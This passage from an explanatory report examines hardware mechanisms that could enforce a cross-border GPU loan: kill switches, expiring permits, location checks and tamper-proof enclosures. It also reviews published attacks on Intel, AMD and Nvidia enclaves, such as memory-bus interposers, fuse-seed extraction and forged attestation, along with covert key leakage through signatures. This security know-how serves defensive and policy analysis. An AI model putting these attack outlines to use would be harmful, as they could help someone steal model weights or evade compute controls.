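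Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to make a chip destroy or disable itself. A capacitor could send a destructive voltage through the chip, and it might be possible to add one to existing hardware. New chips could be designed with thousands of antifuses scattered through them. These are tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage, which would leave the chip unusable. A more experimental method would burn the chip with nanothermite, a powder that reacts at very high temperature. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) described tests of GPU self-destruction using commercially available products. The method is intended for use with a tamper sensor.

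The sensors need a battery so that an attacker can't disable them by cutting the power, even while the GPUs are in transit. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the alarm circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise the lender might be able to destroy all 10,000 GPUs in a crisis.

### Permits that run out

Offline licensing is a simpler mechanism, in which a chip stops working unless it regularly receives a signed permit. The chip needs no internet connection, because someone can carry the permit to it on a storage device. Intel On Demand, a commercial precedent, sells licences that unlock features of Intel's processors.

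Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes the following procedure:

1. When the chip starts, its usage allowance is zero. It generates a large random number.
2. The borrower sends this number to the lender.
3. If the lender approves, it signs the number and returns it as a permit.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
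5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another permit.

The random number prevents the borrower from reusing an old permit. The chip stops by default because the borrower controls the machine and could block an "off" signal from the lender.

Petrie would put thousands of independent copies of this circuit in each chip, each controlling a small but essential function such as routing data. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without breaking the chip. The copies contain no secret key for an attacker to extract. Each copy needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 copies would use 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. With 1,000 copies per chip and two permits a day for each copy, the lender would sign about 230 permits per second across all the loaned chips, which an ordinary server could do.

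The design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, the size of the loan. But the main adversary Petrie considers is a secret billion-dollar project outside government, and stopping a state is a more ambitious goal. The circuits must also be built into the chip from the start. Petrie earlier proposed a firmware version for existing chips, which would be quicker to introduce but easier to attack physically.

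The length of the permits determines how much computing the borrower can do after the lender stops renewing them. At 400 trillion operations per second each, the 10,000 GPUs could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in three months. That is three times the level above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). One-day permits would allow only about 1 percent as many operations. But if the chip measures use rather than elapsed time, the borrower could save up its allowance by leaving machines idle.

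A permit of this kind limits how much the chip computes but not what it computes. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the lender could renew permits only after receiving evidence that the borrower has kept to the agreement. For the loan, that evidence could be proofs or replays of sampled answers.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A lender may also want to know that the GPUs are still at the agreed site. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, can send a chip a random number and measure how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres is at most

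*d* = 300 × *t* / 2.

A 10-millisecond round trip allows at most five milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. A round trip that short to a landmark in Singapore would show that the chip wasn't in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away.

The chip is usually much closer than this limit because light travels through optical fibre at only about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours, and every millisecond the chip spends signing its reply adds 150 kilometres to the limit. Estimates based on typical internet delays are more precise but easier to manipulate. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a cheater could use a private cable or a satellite link to reply faster than expected and appear closer. No link can beat the speed-of-light limit, however, and slowing the reply only makes the chip appear farther away. The lender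 could treat any chip as missing unless its reply proves it is close enough.

The lender would want a landmark near the data centre. A reply within 0.1 milliseconds, including signing time, would place the chip within 15 kilometres. Using several landmarks would narrow the area further.

The method fails if the borrower extracts the chip's private key, because the borrower could then copy the key to another device near the landmark and move the GPU anywhere.

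### Limiting the connections between chips

The lender could also divide the GPUs into small groups with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives 128 chips as an example group size, and describes the approach as promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the borrower's code. At that size, the 10,000 GPUs would form about 78 groups. By Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimates for DeepSeek-R1, training produces far more traffic than inference, so a limit anywhere between the two would let answers through but block most gradients.

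Each group could still train a smaller model by itself. At the same speed as before, 128 GPUs would perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half months. New training methods that need less communication would weaken the limit further.

The chips could enforce the grouping with encryption, so that each could read messages only from others in its group. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips might carry gradients between groups. That could make this limit much easier to evade than licensing, where the borrower has to break every chip it wants to use.

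### What each mechanism could enforce in the loan

The table assumes that the borrower hasn't managed to tamper with the hardware.

| Limit | Offline licence | Location check | Small groups | Full flexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use stops when the lender withdraws consent | Yes, when the permit runs out | No | No | Yes, if it requires licences |
| Machines stay at the agreed site | No | Yes, approximately | No | Yes, approximately |
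| No large training run | Only by limiting all use | No | Mostly | Yes |
| No training at all | No | No | No | Yes, if it allows only the agreed program |
| Only the approved model | No | No | No | Yes |
| No forbidden use of the approved model | No | No | No | Partly, with a filter |
| No use of the answers to train other models elsewhere | No | No | No | No |

The lender could also enforce a location limit by combining a location check with a shutoff that stops the chip when it can't reach an approved landmark, but whoever runs the landmarks can then turn off the chips.

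Even a perfect flexHEG device would have little information about what happens outside it. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security holes, where the computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the holes or exploit them.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

An enclosure for a GPU has to keep tools out while letting heat escape. The security modules that banks use consume little power, but a B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat. A protective layer between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure also surrounds the cooler, the heat has to cross the enclosure's boundary. Petrie and Aarne suggest either passing air through metal foam that blocks any straight path for a probe, or keeping liquid in a closed loop inside and transferring only its heat to a second loop outside.

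Repairs are another problem, because a technician who is allowed to open the enclosure can also tamper with it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. At the same rate, 10,000 GPUs would have about five interruptions a day. Manufacturers could seal spare GPUs inside each enclosure so it could keep working after a few failures. Larger enclosures, which can be as big as a server rack or a building, are easier to design, but they contain more parts that might need repair, and an attacker who breaks into one reaches many GPUs at once.

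False alarms would be expensive if the response destroyed the hardware. If every GPU had its own enclosure and each enclosure gave one false alarm per century, the borrower would still lose about 100 of its 10,000 GPUs each year. Erasing only the keys would be cheaper but would protect less well against an open attack.

Existing GPUs are especially hard to protect because firmware changes need the manufacturer's signature, and an added guarantee processor is easier to separate from the GPU than one built into it. Petrie and Aarne also want the extra hardware to be affordable. They roughly estimate that developers would normally tolerate a cost increase of 1 or 2 percent, or about 20 percent if political leaders strongly supported the system.

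### How close the devices are

No complete flexHEG device appears to exist. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described work on a demonstration model made from ordinary parts for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. They didn't intend the model to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use. These projects and the self-destruction tests show that some of the components can be built, but not that the components work together or withstand attack.

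In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. Ansari put FlexHEG and on-chip counting of operations in the "requires R&D" category, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Location checks based on signal delay were rated near-term, though versions that resist tampering still need research. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise finds that most hardware doesn't yet have complete governance functions built into the chip.

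Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that a project costing $10 million to $100 million could develop a working version. Their figures for the separate parts total 40 to 90 person-years. They thought a basic tamper-evident enclosure could be ready in one to three years, and a full system in two to four if it was easy to add to existing servers. Building the technology into new chips would take longer, with one to four years to change the designs and then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace older ones in leading AI development. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Petrie and Aarne wanted devices in large data centres by 2027, which now looks unlikely. A loan of 10,000 GPUs could go ahead before the technology was widely deployed, but it would still need a finished design.

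A lender who shipped GPUs today would therefore have to rely mainly on seals, cameras and perhaps licensing firmware from the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne's timetable is also for a tamper-evident system, which deters a borrower who wants to avoid discovery. They treat an enclosure that could withstand an open attack by a state as a possible separate project. They think states can probably break the best existing enclosures, but they find it hard to estimate the cost of breaking each additional device.

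## What researchers found when they attacked enclaves

No finished flexHEG device exists to attack, so most of the public evidence on sealed computing comes from the enclaves in Intel's and AMD's server processors. Researchers have broken these many times. Until recently, most attacks exploited software flaws that manufacturers could usually fix with updates. In 2025, three attacks instead used small devices attached to a server's memory to exploit a weakness that no update can remove from existing chips. One of these attacks, TEE.fail, needed less than $1,000 of equipment and also undermined Nvidia's GPU enclaves.

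### Early breaks

Intel's first enclave system, SGX (Software Guard Extensions), protects parts of individual programs. In 2018, researchers published Foreshadow, a software attack that extracted SGX attestation keys, which sign an enclave's reports about itself. Intel fixed the flaw with updates and issued new keys.

AMD had more trouble replacing its keys. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) explain that AMD's first enclaves signed every report with one permanent key. In 2019, researchers showed that an attacker could load old, flawed firmware, extract this key and forge reports showing the newest firmware version. Updating the firmware didn't help, because the key stayed the same.

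AMD's current system, SEV-SNP, gives each firmware version its own key. The chip starts from a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly, with fewer repetitions for newer firmware. For example, version 10 might receive the seed after 245 hashes and version 20 after 235. Anyone with version 20's value can hash it ten more times to get version 10's, but nobody can run a hash backwards. So an attacker who breaks old firmware can't pose as new firmware, as long as the root seed stays secret.

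In 2021, researchers got around this protection by disturbing the processor's power supply at a precise moment, which made it skip a signature check. They extracted root secrets from three generations of AMD processors. The attack usually requires opening the server, which AMD's security promises don't cover.

Other researchers have found flaws in SEV-SNP that the host could exploit through software alone. AMD and Google found several in a joint review before its release. After AMD published part of its firmware in 2023, another researcher found more, including some caused by typing errors. Shen and Qin list further attacks from 2024 to 2026, and AMD released updates in response to many of them.

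### Three attacks on the memory bus

A server's main memory is on removable modules outside the CPU. Data travels between the modules and the CPU over exposed electrical connections called the memory bus, so the CPU encrypts an enclave's data before sending it. In the 2025 attacks, researchers placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket.

**Battering RAM** grew out of an earlier attack, BadRAM, which made a memory module misreport its size so that two addresses pointed to the same location. The host could then reach protected memory through the second address. A startup check can detect this, but Battering RAM evades the check by creating the duplicate addresses later, while the server is running. The interposer cost about $50 and worked with DDR4, an older generation of memory.

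**WireTap** recovered an SGX attestation key from a server with DDR4 memory by only observing traffic on the memory bus. According to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM affect only the company's third-generation Xeon processors.

**TEE.fail**, by many of the same researchers, extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues tested it on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of watching a memory bus at about $170,000. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, which any host has.

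On the Intel machine, the team extracted the key that Intel certifies for each processor. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's status check rated it trustworthy. With this key, the researchers could sign valid reports for any software, even software running outside an enclave. That broke both SGX and TDX, Intel's newer system for protecting whole virtual machines.

On the AMD machine, the researchers recovered private signing keys from a standard encryption library inside a confidential virtual machine, even with AMD's newest defence, Ciphertext Hiding, switched on. Ciphertext Hiding stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory but can't stop a device on the bus from doing so. They didn't extract AMD's attestation key, which a separate security processor handles.

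### Why encrypted memory gave away secrets

TEE.fail works because Intel's and AMD's server chips encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes.

Suppose a program stores "yes" or "no" at one address, and the CPU always encrypts "yes" there as 4C91 and "no" as B07E. The host can't decrypt either value, but once it has linked 4C91 to a "yes", it can recognise every later "yes". A program that signs reports fetches values from memory in an order that depends on its secret key, so an observer who can recognise repeated values can work out the key.

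The weights of an AI model are harder to read this way. Encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, and a block of 16 one-byte weights has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to catalogue. In Nvidia's system the weights are also in GPU memory most of the time, which isn't on this bus. But an attacker with a forged attestation report doesn't need to read the weights from memory, because the key server will send the attacker the key to decrypt them.

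Server enclaves also lack integrity protection, which would let the CPU detect that someone has altered data in memory, and freshness protection, which would let it detect that someone has put back an old value that was once correct. Without these, a host can interfere with encrypted memory as well as watch it.

Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had these protections, and its encryption changed each time the CPU wrote to memory. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) notes that this version of SGX resisted this type of attack. But it protected at most 512 megabytes, and Intel wanted server enclaves to protect up to a terabyte. If every 64-byte block needed an eight-byte counter and an eight-byte check value, a terabyte of data would need about 250 gigabytes of extra memory. The CPU would also have to fetch and verify them constantly. Intel gave up the stronger protection partly for speed.

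### From a CPU key to a GPU enclave

The borrower's key server checks a report from the GPU and another from the CPU, but only the CPU's report identifies the program that controls the GPU.

Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's report and combined it with a real GPU report from a different computer. Two applications accepted the combination as proof of Nvidia's protection, although their work was running without it. The researchers did not break into a GPU or extract its root key.

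Linking the CPU and GPU reports more tightly would stop an attacker from borrowing another computer's GPU report. It wouldn't stop a lender that hosts the machines, because the lender has 10,000 genuine GPUs and could connect one to its own unprotected program, forging only the CPU's report. The key server would then send that program the key to the weights.

The lender would need to do this on only one of its 1,250 servers, because they all run the same model. The researchers demonstrated a similar problem on Secret, a blockchain network whose currency was worth $57 million in total. Its computers share one master key, so extracting a private key from a single enclave gave the team access to the whole network's secrets.

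If the borrower hosts the lender's model, it could steal the weights in the same way and forge reports that its machines run only the approved program. An attacker with physical access to one processor can extract its key and use it to forge reports for software running anywhere. This makes TEE.fail close to a class break, an attack that, once developed, works on every device of the same design.

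### What a $1,000 attack changes

A government could easily have paid the earlier estimate of $170,000, so the lower price matters more for everyone else who might get near the machines. At a jointly controlled site, for example, one bribed technician could bring in the equipment without a laboratory or a large budget. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail takes three minutes. Building and testing the equipment takes longer, but an attacker could practise on a server bought for the purpose.

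The attack's low cost also weakens deterrence. A forged report carries a valid signature from a trusted processor, so the borrower would see nothing unusual when its weights leaked. The chance of detection, *p* in the formula *p* × *C* > *G*, would be close to zero unless guards or cameras caught the attacker at the machine. The Hacker News found no evidence in October 2025 that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research, though a careful attacker would leave little evidence.

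### How the manufacturers responded

Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel's notice again calls physical attacks of this kind "out of scope". AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix, for the same reason. Both companies had given similar answers to WireTap and Battering RAM, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

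Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and trusts the provider's physical security, but it does not reassure a borrower whose host is a rival state.

Intel also told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change the memory encryption on existing CPUs with an update. Programmers can add random data to sensitive values so that their ciphertext stops repeating, but The Hacker News reports that this is likely to be expensive. They would have to do it for every secret that passes through memory.

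The main short-term defence is to check where a processor is or who controls it. Intel has proposed certificates in which a machine's owner vouches for the machine. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does the same for chips from several manufacturers. The owner signs a list of its processors' identity numbers, and the verifier rejects any processor that isn't on the list. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

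This method protects against a stranger who attacks a processor at home and passes it off as part of a guarded data centre. Sakurai explicitly assumes that the attacker can't reach the listed machines. That assumption fails if the lender hosts the GPUs, because the lender is then the potential attacker and has physical access to every processor on the list. The method would be more useful at a jointly controlled site, where both countries could sign the list and watch the machines.

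### New attacks in 2026

Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, without any physical device. They used a flaw that AMD had briefly disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the seed but had not properly blocked it from writing to them, which let them recover all 256 bits. The seed lets an attacker forge reports for any firmware version, so AMD's chain of hashes no longer protects these chips.

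The researchers reported the second flaw, which they call BadFuse, in April 2026. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. That is a weak answer for a customer who relies on attestation to detect outdated firmware, since a forged report will show the firmware as current. The flaw from 2021 is in boot code that AMD can't change after manufacturing. A borrower could refuse Milan processors, but it would have to trust that later generations don't have a similar flaw.

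Another attack targeted the connection between the customer and the enclave. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden could silently redirect a customer's connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the redirection. The flaw affected real systems, including one that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages.

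The table compares the main attacks of 2025 and 2026. All of them also require control of the host's software.

| Attack | Target | Physical access | Equipment cost | What it exposed | Manufacturer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Yes | About $50 | Protected memory | Out of scope |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Yes | Under $1,000 | Attestation key | Out of scope |
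| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX with DDR5 | Yes | Under $1,000 | Attestation key | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Yes | Under $1,000 | Signing keys inside the enclave | No fix planned |
| BadFuse | AMD SEV-SNP on Milan | No | None | Root seed | No action necessary |

### Flaws that better design could remove

Many of these attacks depended on design choices that engineers could change. AMD could protect its fuses against writing, and Intel could keep attestation keys out of main memory. Both could return to encryption that changes with every write, if customers accepted slower or smaller enclaves. Putting the memory inside the processor's package, as Nvidia does with its GPUs, would remove the exposed bus, but the owner couldn't replace or expand that memory.

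Other weaknesses exist because the host has physical possession of the machine. The host can disturb the power supply, temperature and clock signal, or open the chips and probe them. Designers can make these attacks slower and more expensive, but can't rule them out.

| Weakness | Example | Can design remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in firmware | Several attacks on SEV-SNP | Yes, usually with an update |
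| Mistakes in permanent boot code or fuses | BadFuse | Yes, but only in new chips |
| Ciphertext that repeats | WireTap, TEE.fail | Yes, in new chips, at some cost in speed or memory |
| No check that memory is unaltered and current | Battering RAM | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Attestation that doesn't identify the machine's location or owner | Redirected connections | Partly, if someone trustworthy vouches for the machine |
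| Host's control of power and clock | The 2021 attack on AMD | No, only made harder |
| Host's freedom to open and probe chips | Attacks on the chip package | No, only made harder |

A better chip design doesn't help with the 10,000 GPUs until someone builds the chip. Sakurai considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026, and Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will concentrate on TDX and add better protection for connected devices and new cryptography. Neither addition would by itself stop ciphertext from repeating in memory.

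### Devices that held

Some devices, including the four top-rated hardware security modules that Petrie and Aarne counted, have a much better public record than server enclaves. Microsoft's Xbox One console, launched in 2013, went more than a decade without anyone publicly breaking its hardware protection, even though owners had the consoles at home and people who wanted to copy games had a reason to attack them.

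These records show that physical possession doesn't guarantee a quick or cheap break. They are weaker evidence about what a state can do, because a state wouldn't publish a successful attack. Security modules are also expensive and uncommon, so fewer independent researchers have probably tried to open them. And a module protects a few small keys inside one enclosure, while a GPU server has to move hundreds of gigabytes between many chips and remove their heat.

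Simpler security chips provide less protection. Many computers store keys in a small chip called a trusted platform module (TPM). In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. That is more than the TEE.fail attack cost, but far less than the value of a leading AI model.

### AI as a finder of flaws

AI makes it easier to search for flaws in enclaves. Manufacturers keep much of their firmware closed, so an attacker first has to work out what it does. Shen and Qin searched old security notices for promising flaws, then spent considerable effort reconstructing AMD's firmware because the notices gave few details. AI models are good at this kind of close code reading, so flaws that once seemed too obscure to exploit may now be worth pursuing.

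Manufacturers can use the same AI models to find mistakes before a chip goes on sale, and can fix many of those found later with updates. Attackers gain more from hardware flaws, because the chips stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use. AI helps less with the physical part of an attack, because someone still has to reach the machine and handle the equipment.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

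AI has also found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption and signatures. On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name any algorithms.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in their own joint statement that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies withheld the details and plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

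The strongest clues point to elliptic-curve cryptography, particularly the widely used P-256, which has 256-bit keys. In separate guidance, the NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384, which has 384-bit keys, and the still larger P-521. From this, Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

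Hurst (2026) disagrees in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, pointing out that the NSA already recommended P-384 before these discoveries, so its wording may not indicate a new attack. But Garrett notes that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 for an important class of website certificates while still accepting 2,048-bit RSA, a common older method. That would be odd if P-256 were still the stronger of the two, as experts had believed. Soghoian (2026) also reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a reliable source told Schneier that P-256 was broken.

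Even if that is true, the attack may need more computing power than most people have. Breaking P-256 should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Cryptographers would call an attack with 2⁹⁰ steps a break, even though it would still need an enormous amount of computing power. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, quotes Schneier's view that the break almost certainly doesn't expose systems in use.

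### What this means for attestation

None of the official statements mentions attestation, but Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sign their attestation reports with elliptic-curve keys. Intel uses P-256, while AMD and Nvidia use P-384. If Valsorda is right, Intel's reports are the most exposed, and AMD's and Nvidia's rely on a method that the NSA still accepts as a temporary measure.

A practical attack on P-256 would let someone calculate a private key from the matching public key, without touching a server. An attacker who did this to Intel's own root key could certify imaginary processors and forge reports for any of them. A list of approved processors wouldn't help, because the forger could copy an approved identity number. TEE.fail would probably remain cheaper for a lender that hosts the machines, so the attack on P-256 would matter more to attackers who can't get near them.

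The borrower's recorded traffic is a more urgent problem than forged signatures, which are useful only while someone still relies on them. The lender can keep the traffic until an attack becomes practical. If a weak elliptic curve protects the exchange that delivers the weights' key to the enclave, the lender could eventually recover that key and decrypt its stored copy of the weights. The borrower can avoid this by using post-quantum encryption for the exchange from the start, which mostly requires new software.

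Signature methods built into hardware are harder to replace, because a chip's permanent boot code checks firmware with a method chosen before manufacturing. Petrie's proposed off-switch has the same problem, because each circuit contains a fixed public key. If the signature method were broken, the borrower could issue its own permits, and no update could fix the circuits. New hardware of this kind should therefore use post-quantum signatures from the start.

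Fully homomorphic encryption is in a better position. It is usually based on learning with errors, a lattice problem, and lattices also underlie the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic published separate AI research on lattices on November 30, and Soghoian reports that outside cryptographers found it interesting but not a threat to cryptography in use. FlashProve relies on hash functions, not elliptic curves.

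The secrecy around the discoveries could itself make a loan harder to negotiate. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has stopped the AI companies' cryptography research and wants a "first look" at any future findings. A Chinese borrower would have to assume that an American lender might know of weaknesses that nobody else had heard about.

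## Building a box that both countries can trust

A Chinese borrower that used American enclaves would rely on a rival's products to protect it from that rival. Attestation can show that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but a genuine chip could still contain a back door, a hidden function that its maker built in. If China supplied the protective hardware instead, an American lender would have the same worry.

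The two countries could check the hardware together, build it together, or each add a device of its own. These approaches work much better for small, simple devices than for modern GPUs.

### What each side fears

The borrower fears that a hidden function could leak its weights or disable its machines. If the lender hosts the machines, a leak is the main danger, because the lender is already on site to collect the data. A hidden off switch adds little, since the lender can already cut the power.

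If the borrower hosts the machines, a leak has to get past the borrower's own network equipment, so a kill switch becomes the bigger worry. Filtering the network might not stop it, because the signal could arrive inside an ordinary customer's prompt, or a timer on the chip could trigger the switch without any signal.

Even a function that both sides have agreed on can hide a leak. Suppose each GPU is allowed to send signed replies to location checks. A common type of signature contains a random number, which anyone who knows the chip's private key can recover. A rigged chip could replace this number with stolen data, scrambled to look random, and the signature would still be valid. With the 384-bit keys that Nvidia uses, each reply could hide up to 48 bytes. At one reply per minute from each of the 10,000 GPUs, a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take more than two and a half years to leak.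 But an encryption key is usually only 32 bytes, so it would fit in a single reply. If the lender already had an encrypted copy of the weights, it could use the leaked key to decrypt them.

The lender fears that a borrower who inspects the design for back doors will also find ways to defeat it. This fear is partly commercial. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect chip companies and their governments to resist inspections that could reveal trade secrets to competitors.

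Cryptographers usually answer the security part with Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The principle applies less well to physical defences, because a plan of an enclosure's sensors shows an attacker where not to drill. But a borrower who hosts 10,000 machines can learn the design by taking a few apart, so keeping it secret mostly gives the lender more time.

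### China's questions about the H20

The H20 is a GPU that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the chip (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

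The regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips have "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies", as translated in Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). It also pointed to US lawmakers' call for tracking in exported chips. Tang reports no technical evidence that the H20 contained a back door.

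Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also argued that its chips should never have them. The main example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the NSA introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the US government to read the encrypted messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access made people distrust it. Nvidia argued that hackers could also exploit any switch built into a chip.

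*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also uses the Clipper chip as a warning, but concludes that well-designed controls need neither secret monitoring nor back doors. It gives the iPhone's security module as a good example, because it blocks unauthorised software while protecting the owner's privacy. This comparison is only partly reassuring for the loan, since an iPhone's owner usually wants that protection, whereas a borrower would be accepting a control that serves its rival.

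Nvidia's denial may well be true, but the company had no way to prove it. As Harack and colleagues point out, showing that something exists is usually much easier than showing that it doesn't. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by August 12, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work. Beijing may have had other motives too, such as helping Chinese chipmakers, but a lender should expect similar suspicion of any box it builds alone.

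### Location checks in American law

The lawmakers made their call in the Chip Security Act, which U.S. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced in May 2025. The bill aims to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips into China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone had illegally diverted a chip.

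Commerce could choose among several methods, including location checks based on signal delay and periodic visits to the data centre. Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.

Inspection visits would add no function to the loaned chips that China might distrust. But China would have to let American inspectors, or inspectors that the US trusts, into its data centres.

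The chip industry has sent mixed signals about whether location checks are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it. Being able to add a function doesn't mean Nvidia has added it, so the remark doesn't contradict the company's denial, but it is unlikely to reassure the Chinese regulator.

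In July 2026, Beijing denounced a plan to add the act and two other chip measures to the annual US defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The text of the defence bill came out on December 8, and the House could vote on it as soon as that week. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. A former White House official told them that it would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require a licence for remote access to AI chips. If the official is right,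 an American lender couldn't ship B200s to a Chinese borrower during those 18 months, and would need a licence to host them for that borrower.

### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. A country that agrees to dismantle warheads has to show that the objects it presents are real warheads, but detailed radiation measurements could reveal their design. The country fears that the measuring device will record its secrets, and the inspectors fear that the country has rigged the device to approve a fake.

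From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on this in the Trilateral Initiative. They concluded that every suitable method could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore developed an information barrier, a device that takes detailed measurements but shows only whether the object passes or fails. The device checked three things:

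- The object contains plutonium.
- It has at most one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, as is typical of weapons material.
- Its plutonium weighs more than an agreed minimum.

If a warhead's ratio were 0.06, for example, the inspector would learn only that it was below 0.1. An alternative was to compare each object with a stored measurement of a known warhead, much as a box for the loan would check a model's weights against the hash of the approved model. Checking the three attributes is more like checking the rule "inference only", which many different models could satisfy.

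The partners built and demonstrated a prototype, and their experts found no technical obstacle to using the method. The project ended mostly for political reasons. The United States wanted to submit intact weapon components, while Russia wanted to melt its plutonium into balls first. Russian officials also failed to get Moscow's approval to negotiate an agreement, and interest faded under new governments in both countries.

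Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, describes the information barrier their scientists designed together, a light, battery-powered device made of standard electronic parts. In 2012 they tested it on samples containing hundreds of grams of plutonium at a nuclear site in Scotland. They improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. It could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the team was still working out how to interpret its results for an unknown object.

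### Who checks the measuring device?

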